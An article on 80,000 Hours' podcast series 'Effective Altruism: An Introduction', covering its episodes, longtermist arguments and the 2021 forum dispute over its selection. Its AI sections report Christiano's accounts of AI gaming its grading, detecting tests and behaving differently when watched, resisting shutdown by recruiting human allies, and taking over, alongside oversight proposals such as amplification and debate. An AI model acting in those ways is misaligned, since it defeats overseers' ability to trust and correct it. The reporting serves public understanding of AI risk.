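# 80,000 Hours' podcast series "Effective Altruism: An Introduction"

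## The launch in April 2021 and the original ten episodes

The careers charity 80,000 Hours launched the podcast feed "Effective Altruism: An Introduction" in April 2021. It collects ten interviews from the charity's main show, *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, for people new to effective altruism. Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible, and the community around that project. The original ten interviews first appeared between September 2017 and September 2020. The feed still exists, though 80,000 Hours replaced two of the interviews later in 2021.

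### Background

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, began in 2011. It researches which careers do the most good and advises people who want to move into them. According to the EA Forum's entry on the podcast, the first episode came out in June 2017. Rob Wiblin, then the charity's director of research, hosted the show. In a recording 80,000 Hours later released about the show's history, Wiblin said he started it out of laziness. He had been interviewing experts for articles about particular problems, found it laborious to write up the interviews, and began posting the recordings instead. Keiran Harris joined him as producer about fourteen episodes in.

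Wiblin and Harris treat an interview as a collaboration. Guests can see the questions beforehand and cut anything they dislike afterwards, because the hosts want to learn how a person sees the world, not catch them out. Wiblin called the method "very softball". It suits an introduction in one respect, since newcomers hear each position from someone who holds it and has had time to put it well, but they don't hear those positions tested by hostile questioning.

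Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told the early history of effective altruism in the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The movement came out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld; LessWrong, an online community based in the San Francisco Bay Area; and Giving What We Can, through which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord encouraged people to give at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. By early 2018 there were about a hundred local groups. Members had also moved beyond global poverty to other cause areas, meaning broad problems that people choose to work on or fund. These included farm animal welfare and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's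 potential.

How to choose among cause areas divides the movement. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. The show notes to *Will MacAskill on what we owe the future* (2022) give MacAskill's argument in four steps:

1. People who will exist in the future deserve some moral consideration.
2. The future could be very big, very long or very good.
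3. People today can reasonably hope to influence whether future people exist and how well their lives go.
4. So making the world better for future generations is a key priority now.

Near-termists prefer to help people or animals alive now or soon, often because the evidence there is stronger. Someone can accept the first two steps and still hold that view if they doubt how much anyone can do about the third.

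### Purpose and format

By 2021 the main show had so many episodes that Wiblin and Harris could no longer sensibly tell new subscribers to go back and listen to most of them. They gave this as the reason for the new feed in 80,000 Hours' *Launching a new resource*, which they also posted on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, on 15 April. They intended the feed for people who preferred listening to reading, and for people who had already read about the central ideas and wanted to hear how 80,000 Hours staff think and talk. It might also suit local groups, some of which already used episodes of the main show for discussion. On the main show, 80,000 Hours suggested that existing listeners share the feed with curious friends.

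The feed opens with episode zero, in which Wiblin explains effective altruism and the series in under ten minutes. The interviews follow at full length, each with a new introduction explaining why it was included and an ending that points to further episodes. A closing recording of about three minutes, "What's next", suggests what to do after the series. According to the running times listed in 80,000 Hours' *Effective Altruism: An Introduction* (2021), eight of the original ten interviews total more than eighteen hours.

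Wiblin said in episode zero that opinion in the movement is mixed. According to the script, which 80,000 Hours quoted in the forum discussion, he cited a 2019 survey in which 22% of people involved in effective altruism thought global poverty should be a top priority, 16% climate change and 11% risks from advanced AI. Respondents could give the top rating to more than one cause. He then told listeners that the selection leaned towards longtermism because 80,000 Hours thought this was a promising way for many of its readers to make a difference. For other subjects, he referred them to the main show's interviews with Rachel Glennerster on global development, Mark Lynas on climate change and Lewis Bollard on factory farming.

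### The ten interviews and the rule of selection

80,000 Hours listed the original ten on the main show in this order:

| No. | Guest | First aired | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holden Karnofsky | 2018 | How a large foundation looks for the best grants |
| 2 | Toby Ord | 2017 | The moral case for the long-term future |
| 3 | Will MacAskill | 2018 | Acting under moral uncertainty |
| 4 | Spencer Greenberg | 2018 | Changing beliefs in line with evidence |
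| 5 | Paul Christiano | 2018 | AI alignment |
| 6 | Philip Tetlock | 2019 | Forecasting |
| 7 | Hilary Greaves | 2018 | Moral cluelessness and population ethics |
| 8 | Benjamin Todd | 2020 | The key ideas of 80,000 Hours |
| 9 | David Denkenberger | 2018 | Feeding everyone through a nuclear winter |
| 10 | Arden Koehler and Benjamin Todd | 2020 | What effective altruism is and how to argue for it |

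Ord, MacAskill and Greaves teach moral philosophy, and Greenberg and Tetlock teach reasoning. Christiano and Denkenberger each work on a particular problem. Todd's first appearance is about careers, and the opening and closing interviews are about effective altruism in general.

Wiblin and Harris said they had prioritized worldview and way of thinking over specific cause areas when choosing episodes. They had seriously considered the Bollard and Glennerster interviews but left them out for this reason. They pointed out that they had also left out any episode on biosecurity, which 80,000 Hours counts among its top problems, and that Karnofsky covers both animal welfare and global development in the first interview. The omission of those two causes was already the most common objection to the list when they announced it.

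Denkenberger's interview looks like an exception to the rule, since few people in the movement work on food supplies after a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours replied on the forum that disaster resilience was not an especially central problem area, and that it included the interview to show entrepreneurship, independent thinking and creativity. That is consistent with the rule, though almost any good interview about a single cause could be justified the same way. Christiano's interview is harder to explain. AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers or users intend, is as much a specific cause as biosecurity, and Wiblin and Harris gave no separate reason for including it in the launch post. Their announcement on the main show also promised something broader, including what people working on several well-known problem areas "are up to and why". In practice, the series left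 out most single-cause interviews but included these two.

### Moral philosophy

Ord's interview supplies the premise for much of what follows. He argues that the welfare of future generations should come first because only a small fraction of the people whose welfare matters are alive today. He thinks this holds whether one starts from consequences, rules of conduct, virtue or common sense.

MacAskill starts from the thought that people in every age have accepted things that later generations found horrifying, and that the present is probably no different. Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy, thought that women had no place in civil society. What should someone do who suspects that their own morality contains errors of this size? MacAskill says most people behave like football fans: they pick a favourite moral theory and act as though it were certainly true. Nobody sensible treats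 ordinary uncertainty like that. If a beer is 99% likely to be delicious and 1% likely to be poisoned, one leaves it alone, because death is far more than 99 times as bad as the beer is good. He proposes the same calculation for moral theories. One assigns each theory a probability *p*, asks how good or bad the action would be according to that theory, *v*, and adds up the results:

expected value of an action = *p*₁ × *v*₁ + *p*₂ × *v*₂ + …

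MacAskill thinks the difficulties would fill many volumes. If one theory requires killing one person to save five and another forbids it, there is no obvious common scale for comparing how much is at stake for each. Some theories only rank actions, so they supply no quantities to multiply. The worst problem is what he calls fanaticism. If a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong has a one-in-a-million probability of being true, the expected wrongness of lying is still infinite, so the calculation forbids a lie that would save a hundred lives. Wiblin adds that a second theory might make the same act infinitely right, which would leave the sum undefined.

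MacAskill's larger proposal is the "long reflection", in which humanity would first reduce existential risk to almost nothing, then spend perhaps ten thousand years working out what is of value before settling the stars. This longtermist answer to moral doubt leaves the hard questions to people with more time to consider them.

Greaves, then director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, raises a different kind of doubt, about the long-term effects of our actions. *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) introduces it with a barista who gives a customer a dollar too little in change. If the customer goes back for it, they slightly delay everyone in the queue. Those delays spread until they change when somebody conceives a child, so a different child is born. After enough generations the whole human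 population is different, and going back for the dollar may have brought about a future Hitler or prevented one.

Greaves is not troubled by the case of going back for the dollar, because nobody has any reason to think it makes the distant future better rather than worse, so the unforeseeable effects more or less cancel. They do not cancel when there are systematic reasons to expect an effect in some direction, as with a policy that speeds up economic growth. There are complicated arguments on both sides, and the right decision depends on probabilities that nobody knows how to assign. The problem affects near-termists too, and Greaves and Wiblin discuss what it means for people who rely on charity recommendations like GiveWell's.

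She also distinguishes between two kinds of risk aversion. A person who wants to be sure of making a difference should avoid work on extinction risk, because the chance that one contribution decides the outcome is minuscule. But risk aversion normally means caution about how the world turns out, and someone who is cautious in that sense has more reason than most to work against extinction.

Population ethics, her other main subject, asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its best-known puzzle is the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Greaves observes that a life "barely worth living" could be eighty years of mild, drab pleasures, one good second, or a life in which ecstasy just outweighs torture. She adds that the conclusion may not be equally repugnant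 in each case.

### Reasoning and forecasting

Greenberg, a mathematician who founded the training site ClearerThinking.org, teaches the most directly usable skill in the series, which is how to update a belief on new evidence. In *How much should you change your beliefs based on new evidence* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he reduces Bayes' rule to one question: how likely is this evidence if my hypothesis is true, compared with if it is false? A ratio of three to one is moderate evidence, thirty to one is strong, and one to one is no evidence. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The starting odds can come from similar cases. Someone who has enjoyed eight of the ten episodes they have heard would start at four to one that they will enjoy the next. If they then notice something that is three times as likely in an episode they would enjoy as in one they wouldn't, the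 odds rise to twelve to one, or about 92%.

Greenberg also warns people inside the movement against disguising their intrinsic values to suit their social circle. An intrinsic value is something a person would still care about if it brought them nothing else. He thinks people often disguise theirs, as when someone claims to cultivate friendships because friends make them more effective. He regards this as self-deception, and possibly harmful.

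Tetlock, a psychologist, has spent about forty years collecting predictions from tens of thousands of people. In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, he answers the objection that political events are unique and so cannot have probabilities. He gathered hundreds of supposedly unique events and tested forecasters on the whole set. The best were well calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. They could distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. In the show notes, 80,000 Hours promised that training can teach people to tell a 56% chance from a 57% one, which is a much finer distinction than 10 to 15 levels across the whole scale would allow.

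Tetlock was by then also studying judgements about what would have happened if history had gone differently. Nobody can check these in the real world, so his forecasters studied runs of the computer game Civilization V, which researchers can replay with one thing changed. Wiblin cared about this research partly for practical reasons, since choosing a career means predicting one's chances in it, and partly for longtermist ones, since better foresight might help people steer events over centuries.

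### Particular problems, careers and the movement

Denkenberger argues that alternative foods could keep anyone from starving if an asteroid strike or a nuclear war blocked out the sun for years, though the usual assumption is that billions would starve. 80,000 Hours qualified his claim with "if he's to be believed". In the other interview about a single problem, Christiano describes how people might hand decisions over to AI systems and how well or badly that could go.

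Karnofsky, who by 2018 was running the foundation Open Philanthropy, opens the series by discussing philanthropy's great successes. He says the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill came when they did because a donor took a risky bet on a new idea. He looks for similar bets with a budget of more than $200 million a year. In the eighth interview, Todd, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, turns to the individual, discussing the charity's moral positions, its general recommendations and some common misreadings of its advice.

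The last interview, between Todd and his colleague Arden Koehler, is the only one in the series to discuss at length what effective altruism is. 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on the core of effective altruism* lists the topics: why it is more than giving money to fight poverty, whether it includes a duty to give, the rigorous argument for its importance, and how to explain it to someone who has never heard of it. They also discuss objections. In the forum post that accompanied the episode, *What actually is the argument for effective altruism*, Todd wrote that he did not think the objections to the argument's premises worked as they stood, and that he wanted to see people improve them. He expected most of the best criticism to concern effective altruism in practice rather than its underlying ideas.

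## What the original episodes told newcomers about AI

A newcomer who played the original ten interviews in order heard about AI first from Karnofsky, a funder, and then from Ord, a moral philosopher. Wiblin disclosed that both had ties to 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky helped give away money from Good Ventures, the charity's largest funder, and Ord was one of the charity's trustees. Christiano, the first guest who worked on AI himself, came fifth, and 80,000 Hours removed his interview later in 2021.

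### AI as a philanthropic bet

In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Karnofsky arrives at AI by applying a general test for choosing causes. A cause is important if success would help a great many people a great deal, neglected if little money already goes to it, and tractable if a win looks realistic. Open Philanthropy's staff listed every global catastrophic risk they had heard of, from asteroids to geomagnetic storms, and for each one talked to a couple of experts and read a few papers. Karnofsky expected such risks to be neglected because neither governments nor companies have much incentive to worry about very unlikely worst cases. He rated AI very important and very neglected, but was less sure that it was tractable.

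Karnofsky thinks AI is important because it could become what he calls transformative, changing the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Upheavals of that size have usually come from new technology, and humans dominate stronger animals because they can invent it. A computer that did the same thinking faster would speed up invention. It might only need to read scientific papers and propose good experiments, not match every human ability. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, by 2038, at 10% or more.

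Karnofsky admitted that the estimate rested on little evidence. It came from conversations with technical advisers and some internal analysis, which he didn't think Open Philanthropy had done especially well. He thought surveys of AI researchers were a poor guide too, because getting the most out of today's systems is different from predicting what systems will do decades from now. The foundation was about to advertise a job for someone to study only this question. Karnofsky was willing to act on the estimate anyway because of what he calls hits-based giving, in which one huge success can justify funding ten projects that each have a 90% chance of failing.

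Karnofsky worried about two kinds of harm. A state that got advanced AI before its rivals might gain the sort of lead a couple of countries had at the start of the Cold War, and misuse it. Or the AI might cause an accident by pursuing a badly designed goal. Told to maximise the money in a bank account, a very capable system might find ways that are clever, illegal and destructive. Many things people want are also too vague to write down as a goal. He described an experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading AI labs, in which people taught an AI to do a backflip by judging its attempts, though they couldn't have defined a backflip in code.

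Nobody could make detailed plans for a technology that didn't exist, so Open Philanthropy set out to build a research field. Karnofsky wanted hundreds or thousands of people to have spent their careers on AI's dangers by the time they became urgent. Donors had done something similar for geriatrics by paying for professors, students and conferences. Nanotechnology and cryonics were warnings, because their promoters had publicized them beyond what the science supported, and academics came to treat the subjects as illegitimate.

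Open Philanthropy made a different sort of bet with its grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit trying to make AI both safer and more capable. Karnofsky thought that safety jobs at a leading lab would make the field respectable, and that governments would turn to such labs for advice if transformative AI looked close. Most of the other labs didn't need a foundation's money. Open Philanthropy received a seat on OpenAI's board, which Karnofsky filled, and he said further support would depend on whether OpenAI was becoming really focused on safety. He was optimistic, though he mentioned many disagreements. Wiblin didn't ask whether the grant might also speed up the technology that worried them both.

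Karnofsky had once criticized this line of thought. In 2012 he wrote against the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly because he knew of nobody who both understood AI systems deeply and shared its fears. He later decided he had misread the experts' silence, since people can work on AI all day without thinking about its future risks. Wiblin objected that people with odd views always have a story about why the experts reject them, and Karnofsky agreed that such a story is never enough. Karnofsky also asked which existing institution should do the work. He thinks universities reward new discoveries much more than preparation for future ones.

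### The argument from the long-term future

In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, Wiblin (2017) told listeners that much of 80,000 Hours' advice would make little sense without the ideas in the interview. Ord starts from the premise that people matter equally whenever they live, and in 2017 he used "longtermism" for this premise alone.

He then estimates how many people that could involve. Civilisation has lasted about 10,000 years and *Homo sapiens* about 200,000. If the species lasts as long again, the future will be twenty times as long as civilisation so far (the transcript mistakenly has "200 times"). The Earth should stay habitable for at least another 500 million years. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds 2,000 years of civilisation on average if the future lasts 200,000 years, and five million if it lasts 500 million.

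Ord argues that some losses are permanent. Later generations can usually fix their own problems better than their ancestors could, so a long future doesn't by itself give the present generation special power over it. But extinction can't be reversed, and a worldwide dictatorship might be stable enough that nobody could ever escape it. These are existential risks, and people living just before such a catastrophe have an influence over the future that no later generation will have.

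Ord also argues that the danger is unusually high now. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of natural hazards, so the natural risk of extinction can't be much more than one in 2,000 per century. Since the 1940s people have been able to build weapons that might destroy everyone. He puts the total risk for this century at one in six, more than 300 times the natural rate, but this figure is his judgement rather than a calculation.

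AI comes up mainly in this interview. When Wiblin asks which threats worry him most, Ord names AI first and synthetic biology second. He argues at length for caring about existential risk, but only very briefly for believing that AI is the largest one. He thinks AI will very likely be the most powerful technology of the century, but he gives no separate probability for an AI catastrophe and doesn't explain how one would happen. Instead, he refers listeners to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

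To people who think extinction very unlikely, Ord replies with some arithmetic. Suppose the risk is the same in every century, and call it *r*. Humanity can then expect to last about 1/*r* centuries, so removing this century's risk gains:

*r* × 1/*r* = 1 century

The answer is the same whether *r* is one in six or one in a million, because anyone who thinks the risk is tiny must also expect a very long future. But a gain of one century is modest compared with five million years. The enormous figures depend on the risk falling sharply after this century. Ord expects that it can, if humanity reaches what he calls a safe position and takes few risks from then on. He says more realistic models make the future matter even more, but he doesn't set one out.

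The philosophical objection Wiblin heard most often was the person-affecting view, that ethics is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people. If that is right, people who never come to exist lose nothing. Ord replies that nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a person whose life was nothing but torment, so people who don't yet exist must count for something. His opponents can answer that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. Ord tests this with three options: create nobody, create someone with a modest life, or create the same person with an excellent life. If creating a happy person is neutral, the second and third options are each exactly as good as the first, and so as good as each other. But the excellent life is plainly better than the modest one.

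Defenders of the person-affecting view can avoid the contradiction by saying that the options can't be fully compared, rather than that they are exactly equal. Ord mentions such repairs without going into them, and says philosophers have been trying to make the view work since 1967 but haven't agreed on a version that does. Wiblin had already told listeners that he strongly agreed with Ord, so nobody in the interview defends the view. Ord adds that even if it were true, extinction would be terrible because it would destroy what earlier generations handed down and prevent everything humanity might still achieve.

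### AI alignment and the handover of control

Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave listeners a much fuller account of what might go wrong. He describes AI alignment as being about what a system is trying to do. Developers can easily train a system to raise profits, or to get users to press a button saying it did well, because those things are easier to measure than good government. His example is the algorithm that chooses videos on YouTube. If its goal is slightly wrong, people spend more time on YouTube without their lives getting better. As machines make more of the world's decisions, the world moves towards whatever goals developers have managed to give them. A system may also behave well throughout training and then do something catastrophically different in use.

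Many people who worried about AI in 2018 expected slow progress and then a sudden leap, over days or months, to something far beyond human ability. Christiano expected a more gradual change, but by this he meant perhaps two years between AI having a very large economic effect and AI doing literally everything. He compares computing power with brains, where each tenfold increase is roughly one step in a series from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans. An AI at the level of a crow could already load trucks and work on building sites. It might even beat people at science if designed for it, since a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can outplay any human at chess.

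He therefore thought the first AI to match humans would appear in a world already full of AIs nearly as capable. Its makers would have little time to be careful and no overwhelming lead. The AI couldn't seize every poorly defended computer on the internet, because less capable AIs would have taken those already.

In this picture, people lose control through many separate decisions, most of them reasonable. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that no human can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can reject whatever they don't understand and give up much of what AI could do for them. Anyone who always rejects such proposals will fall behind competitors who don't. Christiano says competition is "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem, then adds that perhaps a third of the problem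 would remain without it, because most people want to be richer next year anyway.

The accelerator case also shows why ordinary training eventually fails, since a human can't reward good answers without being able to recognise them. Christiano's main proposal, iterated amplification, tries to make the overseer more capable along with the AI:

1. A human trains a weak AI and can easily judge its work.
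2. When the AI is about as capable as the human, the human takes on several copies of it as assistants.
3. The human and the copies together train a more capable AI.
4. Copies of that AI become the new assistants, and the process repeats until the human has very little left to do.

Christiano hopes that the overseeing team will always be smarter than the AI it is training, and that each new AI will stay aligned because an aligned team trained it. The second hope matters more, because a fault in one version would become a fault in the overseer of the next.

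His other method is debate. One AI gives an answer, a second attacks it with any argument it can find, and a human judges. If the first AI can answer every attack, that suggests no attack would have worked, so the human may be able to trust an answer they couldn't have found alone. In the show notes, 80,000 Hours pointed out that nobody knew whether honesty or persuasive lying is the winning strategy in such a debate.

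Christiano wasn't confident that alignment was hard. He thought the largest uncertainty about the outcome was how hard the problem was, followed by how companies and governments would behave. Technical research done in advance came third, but it was far easier to increase. When Wiblin asked for the best arguments against working on alignment, Christiano said that engineered pandemics might deserve the effort more. Another argument was that developers might solve an easy problem in the normal course of business, while only government action would help with a very hard one. He replied that the difficulty could well be somewhere in between, and that early research was the way to find out.

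### What the case borrows from longtermism

By the time Todd was interviewed about the charity's key ideas in 2020, 80,000 Hours counted shaping the development of AI among its most pressing problems. The reason was largely the one Ord had given three years earlier, that AI is one of the main threats to a very long future. By contrast, none of the questions 80,000 Hours used to introduce the closing interview requires a listener to accept longtermism or worry about AI.

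A near-termist can accept most of what Karnofsky and Christiano say. When AI will become transformative and whether its developers can control it are factual questions, and a catastrophe would kill people who are already alive. About 7.6 billion people were alive in 2018, so a research programme that cut the chance of AI killing everyone by one in 100,000 would save 76,000 of them on average. Karnofsky said that GiveWell's recommended charities could prevent an infant's death for a few thousand dollars. If that figure is $3,000, the programme would save more lives per dollar than the charities if it cost less than about $230 million.

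The weak point is the figure of one in 100,000, which nobody can measure. A near-termist who distrusts such guesses will prefer bed nets, which researchers can test in trials. The guess matters much less to a longtermist, because if all the people of the next 200,000 years count, even a far smaller reduction in risk outweighs almost anything else.

Karnofsky was uneasy about letting that reasoning decide everything. He noticed that a foundation's whole budget could go to chickens, the global poor or the distant future depending on how it answered a few philosophical questions. He responded with worldview diversification, which means splitting resources among several moral outlooks instead of giving everything to the one judged most likely right. Wiblin objected that the categories were arbitrary, since one could as easily divide the future into centuries and give each a share. Karnofsky conceded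 that a "worldview" is a fuzzy idea and that the split rests partly on intuition.

Christiano came to AI through longtermism. He began as a utilitarian who expected future populations to be very large, and asked which features of the present would last. His answers were extinction and the values of whoever ends up in control, and AI seemed the most likely way for those values to change. But his account of alignment doesn't depend on that reasoning. Someone who cares only about the next ten years has the same reason to want AI systems that do what people intend.

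### What the speakers did and said later

In 2020 Ord published *The Precipice*, the book he was writing when he was interviewed. In it he again estimates the total risk for this century at one in six, and he estimates the risk from AI at one in ten, more than half of the total. According to 80,000 Hours, the UN Secretary-General's plan for his second term refers to the book extensively.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. His twenty-year forecast has twelve years left.

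Judging an AI's attempts, as in the backflip experiment, became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) credits Christiano with inventing it at OpenAI. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His views also became much more urgent. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In *Driverless*, the journalist Wells (2026) quotes his opening claim that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and that a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as one trying to stop the US military.

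His reasons continue those he gave in 2018. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, reports his worry that training rewards AI for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him saying that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour. In 2018 he had described AI that behaves well in training but differently in use as a research problem. By 2026 he was also describing how an AI might resist a shutdown by recruiting human allies and leaving the public unsure whether to blame the AI or the government.

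Constantin (2026) reports, in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, that he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10%. In his interview with Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. The two numbers are compatible, since an AI could have that power and not use it. They also fit the earlier interview, in which he expected "gradual" change to take about two years. His timeline has changed, however. In 2018 he thought there was a reasonable chance that AI would replace most human work within twenty years, but saw no compelling evidence that it would.

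He had also hoped in 2018 that if catastrophe looked possible within two years, the labs would urgently seek out safety researchers. In 2026 he wanted the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal the most powerful systems, and the labs could not slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping such systems under control. His remaining hope was that AI systems would work out the solution themselves while they were rapidly improving. This is close to his 2018 proposal that copies of each AI help oversee the next.

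## The dispute over the selection and the changes of 2021

The argument began about four hours after 80,000 Hours announced the feed on the EA Forum. Early on 16 April, Brian Tan wrote that a series called "Effective Altruism: An Introduction" shouldn't lean so heavily towards longtermism. He wanted to add Bollard's interview on factory farming and one on global health, either dropping two episodes or expanding the list to twelve. Forum members score each other's posts, and Tan's comment received 94 points, twice as many as the announcement. The discussion under the announcement grew to 54 comments and continued into May.

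Several of the critics were sympathetic to longtermism. Tan generally agreed with it, and Gregory Lewis called himself a longtermist. Tan worried that listeners who weren't drawn to longtermism would decide the movement had nothing for them, when they might have been happy working on health or animals. He thought this would hurt longtermists too, because a larger movement would have more people in government and other influential jobs. A commenter from Poland said that people there mostly came to effective altruism through animal advocacy.

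### How longtermist the list was

Wiblin and Harris had written that the selection "leans towards" longtermism. Lewis thought "almost exclusively" was more accurate. He counted longtermism as the subject of three of the ten interviews, while Tan put the longtermist share of the content at about 95%. Both numbers can be reached from 80,000 Hours' original list:

| Type of interview | Guests | Number |
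|---|---|---|
| Longtermism, or a cause that longtermists favour | Ord, Christiano, Denkenberger | 3 |
| Philosophy or forecasting, leaning longtermist in Lewis's view | MacAskill, Greaves, Tetlock | 3 |
| General or mixed | Karnofsky, Greenberg, Todd, Koehler and Todd | 4 |
| Global health or animals | None | 0 |

Lewis's three are presumably those in the first row. Tan didn't explain his 95%, but there are two ways to get it. One is to treat everything as longtermist unless it concerns global health or animals. If those subjects fill half of Karnofsky's interview, the longtermist share is 9.5 out of 10. This is unfair to Greenberg, whose lesson on weighing evidence is as useful to someone choosing a malaria charity as to someone worried about extinction. The other way is to ignore the general material and compare only the time spent on particular causes. Three whole interviews then stand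 against part of Karnofsky's. If that part is a sixth of an interview, or about 26 minutes, the share is:

3 ÷ (3 + 1/6) ≈ 95%

Lewis also doubted the reasons given for the selection. Wiblin and Harris had said that Karnofsky's interview already covered animals and global development. Lewis replied that it covered longtermism and AI at least as much, yet Ord and Christiano still had their own episodes. He also found it suspicious that the interview chosen to show creativity and independent thinking was about a longtermist project.

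On 21 April, 80,000 Hours gave a better reason for leaving out Bollard and Glennerster. It said that they each discuss how to make progress within one cause and do not argue that near-term work should come before long-term work, which made them an odd fit for a series about choosing between causes. This is a fair point, but it applied equally to Christiano and Denkenberger.

### The disclaimer and the survey

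Wiblin's first defence was that episode zero had warned listeners about the longtermist slant and told them where to hear about other causes. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, doubted that newcomers would remember this. He imagined someone who tries the feed on a friend's recommendation, learns a lot without always paying close attention, and barely remembers the opening by the end. This listener concludes that effective altruists care more about weird, abstract things than about people suffering today, and loses interest. Nanda suggested repeating the point in the closing recording, when listeners would know enough to understand it. He also acknowledged that 80,000 Hours would be misleading people about its own views if it gave equal time to causes it ranked lower.

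Commenters also questioned the survey figures in episode zero, where Wiblin had said that 22% of respondents thought global poverty should be a top priority. One of them objected that 22% had called it *the* top priority, and that about 62% had put it at or near the top. Neil Dullaghan, who had written up the survey for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, explained what the number meant:

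- Of 2,164 respondents, 476 (22%) gave global poverty the highest rating.
- Of those 476, 356 gave another cause the same rating, and only 120 (5.5% of all respondents) gave it to global poverty alone.
- When a later question made people choose one of five causes, 32% of 2,023 respondents chose global poverty.

Wiblin's wording was therefore about right, though the 22% figure understates how many people would put global poverty first if they had to choose. The survey also supports the critics, because only AI had its own interview even though, by the figures in episode zero, twice as many people gave the highest rating to global poverty as to AI.

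### Whom an introduction should represent

The philosopher Michael Plant compared the feed to a course on political ideologies that hurries through conservatism and liberalism to dwell on the merits of socialism. Students, he said, would think the teacher was incompetent or pushing an agenda. Plant said that altruists can try to help future generations, people alive now or animals alive now, and that an introduction can't in good faith concentrate on only one of these groups.

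Rob Bensinger, who disclosed that he was a longtermist focused on existential risk, replied that this division was partly an accident of who had founded the movement. He said one could just as well divide altruism into creating good experiences and preventing bad ones, and demand equal time for both. He also worried that a movement could never drop a mistaken idea if every introduction had to include it. If effective altruists had once taken nationalism seriously and later found good reasons to reject it, he argued, they shouldn't have to keep presenting it as a view worth considering. Lewis answered that this would matter only if the movement had abandoned global health, and that it hadn't.

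Bensinger wanted many competing introductions, each with a definite point of view, because he thought that trying to please everyone produces mediocre work. In his view, people who disliked this list could make their own. He also wanted critics to argue that longtermism was false rather than that many members rejected it. Wiblin, speaking for himself, also favoured a range of introductions. Tan and Plant replied that no rival could reach nearly as many people as 80,000 Hours, which Plant described as the movement's largest single source of newcomers. Plant thought this gave the charity a duty to be impartial and inclusive, like a public broadcaster.

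Aaron Gertler, who sent out the movement's newsletter, thought that introductions should be balanced as a whole but that each one didn't need to be. For example, Giving What We Can explained effective altruism mostly through global development, and some issues of his newsletter were mostly about AI because that month's best links were. He would have worried if MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* had left out animals, since a book like that could shape how the world saw the movement, but he didn't think old podcast episodes had that much influence. Tan agreed with most of this. But 80,000 Hours had designed the series for sharing, and Tan said that without an episode or two on near-term causes he would only share the feed with people interested in longtermism.

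Ryan Carey, who had helped start the forum, thought that a movement for doing the most good should find the biggest problems and present them candidly, not choose its message by counting members' preferences. He compared including a cause because people liked it to donating to guide dogs because people liked guide dogs. An anonymous commenter called the comparison unfair because near-termists in the movement, unlike most people who give to guide dogs, are trying to do as much good as possible. They reach a different answer, the commenter said, because they start from different assumptions.

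Carey then appealed to experts, naming Christiano, MacAskill, Greaves, Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman as people who had thought hardest about priorities. The anonymous commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's experts divided their funding roughly evenly between longtermist and near-termist work, and asked which of Carey's experts would leave poverty and animals out of an introduction. Carey named none, and said he trusted experts to identify the top priorities but not to decide the messaging. Denise Melchin doubted that the subject had experts in the usual sense. She would defer to an electrician about wiring, but she thought the study of global priorities was too young for anyone to be that far ahead of other well-informed members.

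Carey's own evidence also supported a compromise. He said that highly engaged members favoured AI and other longtermist causes over global poverty by four to one. Tan replied that even this ratio didn't justify a list that was 95% longtermist. A four-to-one split of ten episodes would give two to global poverty.

### The two substitutions

80,000 Hours answered the main complaint on the evening of 16 April, a day after the launch. Wiblin and Harris had already intended to make a second collection about the variety of work in the movement, and now promised to produce it as soon as they could. They also said they would add an interview with Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, to the introduction feed.

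Wiblin and Harris said they had decided on the Cotra interview independently of the criticism. By their account, they had settled the original list in 2020, before the interview existed. The interview came out on 19 January 2021, almost three months before the launch, so they had time to include it. Still, their account is believable, because no critic had asked for Cotra and they announced the change quickly. They did say that her interview would be more neutral about longtermism than the one it replaced, an advantage the critics would welcome.

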